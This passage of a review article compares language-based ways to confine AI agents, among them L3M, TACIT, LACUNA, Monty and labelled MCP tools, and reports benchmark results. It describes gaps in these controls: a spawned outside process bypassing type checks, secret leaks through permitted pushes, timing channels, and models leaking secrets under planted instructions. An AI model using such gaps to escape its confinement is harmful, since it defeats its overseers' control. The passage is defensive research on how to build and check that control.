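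If the program also tried to fetch a web page, the compiler would reject it because its type doesn't list `NetEffects`. If the agent added that class to the type, the program would compile, but L3M would offer it as a tool only if the agent already held a network token. Writing a program therefore never gives the agent a new permission. A person can also tell from the type which permissions a program needs, without reading the code.

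Lean code can run while it is still being compiled, so L3M checks the program's syntax before compiling it and rejects forms that could run at that stage. Eisenach and colleagues proved that an accepted program contains no forbidden syntax and that every definition it names directly is on the permitted list. They haven't proved that all the checks together confine a malicious program, but they argue this from the design and support it with tests.

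These programs can't run a shell or build software, so L3M handles builds separately. A person reads and approves a Makefile, and L3M stores a fingerprint of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. If the agent edits any of them, L3M blocks the build until a person approves it again. The model also can't add arguments. As a result, `make clean` always runs the instructions that somebody read, though that person may have misjudged their effects.

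Each of L3M's theorems covers a single check, and none covers a whole session. The claim that the checks work together rests on an argument, not a proof. The theorems also do not rule out leaks through permitted actions, since an agent that can read a secret key can copy it into a file that it is allowed to push. The trusted base includes Lean's compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git and the model provider's interface. The guarantees do not cover the unsandboxed shell, which an agent can use only if a person grants access.

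### How much work the agent can still do

Eisenach and colleagues measured the loss on 37 Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Code had finished in a median of at most an hour in a public run. All attempts used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task and 75 minutes per attempt. Claude Code ran with its permission checks off, and its shell had network access. The last three columns are averages over successful attempts.

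| Agent | Solved within three attempts | Model calls | Tokens (millions) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disagreements refused | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
| L3M with tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| L3M with tame tools, no agent-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

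L3M solved 41.7% of tasks with the shell and 27.0% without it, from which the researchers conclude that tools that declare their effects deliver about two thirds of what the shell does. The loss is larger when measured by successful attempts, which fell from 34 to 18, or 53% of the number with the shell. The agent with the shell more often solved the same task repeatedly, which matters to users who don't want to run each task three times.

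The sample is also small, at 37 tasks. The 27.0% is ten tasks, and one more would have raised the ratio from 65% to 71%. The 41.7% matches 15 tasks out of 36 but no whole number out of 37, so one task may be missing from that run. The gain of 2.7 percentage points from agent-written programs is a single task. Five of the 18 successful attempts used such programs, and the researchers had not tuned the instructions to encourage them.

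Claude Code solved more than twice as many tasks as L3M with tame tools. Much of this gap isn't due to declared effects, since L3M was 17.8 points behind even with a shell. It also used 74% more tokens than Claude Code per successful attempt. Eisenach and colleagues attribute both differences to L3M being an untuned first version. The token figures partly support this explanation, because L3M used about as many tokens with the shell as without it. But these averages cover only the tasks that each version solved, and the version with tame tools may have solved easier ones.

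Reviewing shell calls didn't measurably change the success rate, but it doubled the number of model calls and raised token use by 66%. About 90% of the reviewed calls were judged safe, about 6% moved to a tame tool, and 2.4% ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle. Review would therefore spare people most interruptions. The test doesn't show how many harmful commands the reviewer would catch, because it measured only completed tasks.

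The loss without a shell is in the same direction as the results of Mak and colleagues' office tests. The comparison within L3M is direct because only the tools changed, while the model and runtime stayed the same.

### Other languages that expose an agent's effects

Most models have seen little Lean code, and other researchers have sought similar guarantees in other languages. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use Scala 3, whose compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities it retains. Their system, TACIT, puts secret data in a container that accepts only functions with no capabilities. A function that counts the words in a secret document compiles, but one that writes the document to a file does not, because its type includes the file as a capability. The result of a permitted function also stays in the container, so the agent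 can process a secret without reading it.

Two models were tested on 131 trials each, including planted instructions and direct requests for secrets. Neither model leaked anything with the container, but without it Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, one of the compiler's experimental features, and TACIT's own library. It doesn't cover indirect signals, such as a program that takes longer when a secret begins with a certain letter.

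Writing typed programs did little harm to agents' performance in these tests. On simulated airline and retail tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a benchmark of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. But that small drop doesn't measure the effect of losing the shell, because the agent could still run shell operations through a typed function. Odersky and colleagues concede that when a program starts an external command, the guarantee is only as strong as that of a list of permitted commands, and they recommend adding a sandbox.

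*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Scala and focuses on programs that fail halfway. Suppose a program subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the task requires a number. In Python, the subtraction would happen before the error appeared. LACUNA checks the types of the whole program before running it and rejects it, so the balance stays at 100. The check can't prevent failures that arise only during the run, such as a lost connection after the first of two payments.

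LACUNA lost more in performance. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek's V4 Flash model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is about as large as the one L3M showed without its shell, though the paper calls the results "on par". The model often wrote code that failed to compile, including 22.4% of its programs on the retail tasks. LACUNA also shares TACIT's weak point, since a program can bypass the type checks by starting an outside process. A compiler setting forbids this, and Zhao and colleagues recommend turning it on.

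A program may also start further agents, which may start more. LACUNA lets the developer cap the depth of this nesting at run time. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds the cap into its formal definition of an agent call. A call with a limit of 3 can produce only programs whose own agent calls have a limit of at most 2, so the nesting must end, whatever the model writes.

Some designs use a small new language. Unlike Python and Bash, *Quasar* (2025) separates a program's internal code, such as loops and calculations, from the external calls that affect the world. A developer can label each external call with the resources it uses. In *SPA* (2026), an agent writes a plan from six kinds of step, and only tool steps can have external effects. The agent must also give a reason for each tool step, which may help a reviewer but proves nothing about the step's effect.

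Restricted interpreters let the agent keep a familiar language. Pydantic, a software company, built Monty to run a subset of Python without access to files, the network or environment variables. A program can call only the functions that the developer provides, such as `list_files` and `delete_file` in the clean-up example. According to its documentation, Docs.rs' *monty 0.0.21*, the interpreter starts in microseconds and is still experimental. The restriction holds only if the interpreter has no flaws, so a cautious developer can run it inside a second sandbox, as Willison did in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*.

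An interpreter like this makes the agent's own code harmless, but not the functions it calls. If a developer adds a function `run(command)` that passes text to a shell, the agent can again run opaque shell commands.

Agent libOS, which Eisenach and colleagues consider the closest system to L3M, also lets agents write new tools without gaining permissions. It relies on checks made while the agent runs and doesn't prove theorems about them. Zhang reports no unauthorised effects (0 of 119) and no wrongly refused actions (0 of 119) in tests, and says the results are specific to the configurations tested.

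### Who vouches for a declaration?

Declaring a tool's effects is useful only if the declaration is accurate, and agents increasingly use tools written by third parties. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that MCP's descriptions of effects are minimal and optional, and that the standard includes advice to developers not to trust the tools.

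One proposal would require every tool to carry labels stating what it can do (read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. In the proposal's example, an agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and then emails the reason to a colleague. If the calendar tool labels the appointment private and the email tool is labelled "external write", a runtime can block the message.

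Doshi and colleagues modelled this in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. It quickly found sequences that leak private data when there were no rules about the labels, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule the meeting and notify people under those rules. The search covers only the model, which assumes that every label is correct. For tools from an open market, the researchers suggest relying on trusted vendors or certification, and they restrict their proposal to agents with one narrow task. Labelling a shell "execute" would be accurate but would leave its effects unknown.

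The alternative is to derive the declaration from the tool's code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that is described as writing text to a file but also sends usage statistics over the network. The paper's prototype analyses the tool's source code and lists both effects in a summary. A runtime can then refuse the tool while the agent is working on confidential code, even if the tool's author didn't declare the network access.

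Analysis of the code shows that the tool writes a file but not which one, so the tool's author has to wrap each write in a small sandbox that receives the permitted folders with every call. A second analysis confirms that every write uses the sandbox and that the code can't change the sandbox's settings. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs evidence that the server is running the code that was analysed. Adam and colleagues suggest using special hardware to provide it.

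They compared four kinds of protection on three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox in each tool | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These results are preliminary. The researchers designed the scenarios, replayed recorded sessions and supplied the right policy for each situation. A real system would have to get that policy from a person or a model. The analysis works on tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where complete analysis is much harder and would reject harmless tools more often.

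L3M narrows the spec-reality gap in a similar way, since the compiler limits each tool to its listed effect classes. Part of the gap remains because a developer must correctly declare how far each class can be undone, and the code that carries out the operations on the real machine must match the model in the proof.

Adam and colleagues' analysis also stops when a tool starts a shell command. The prototype then runs the command under `try` and checks the file changes when the command ends.
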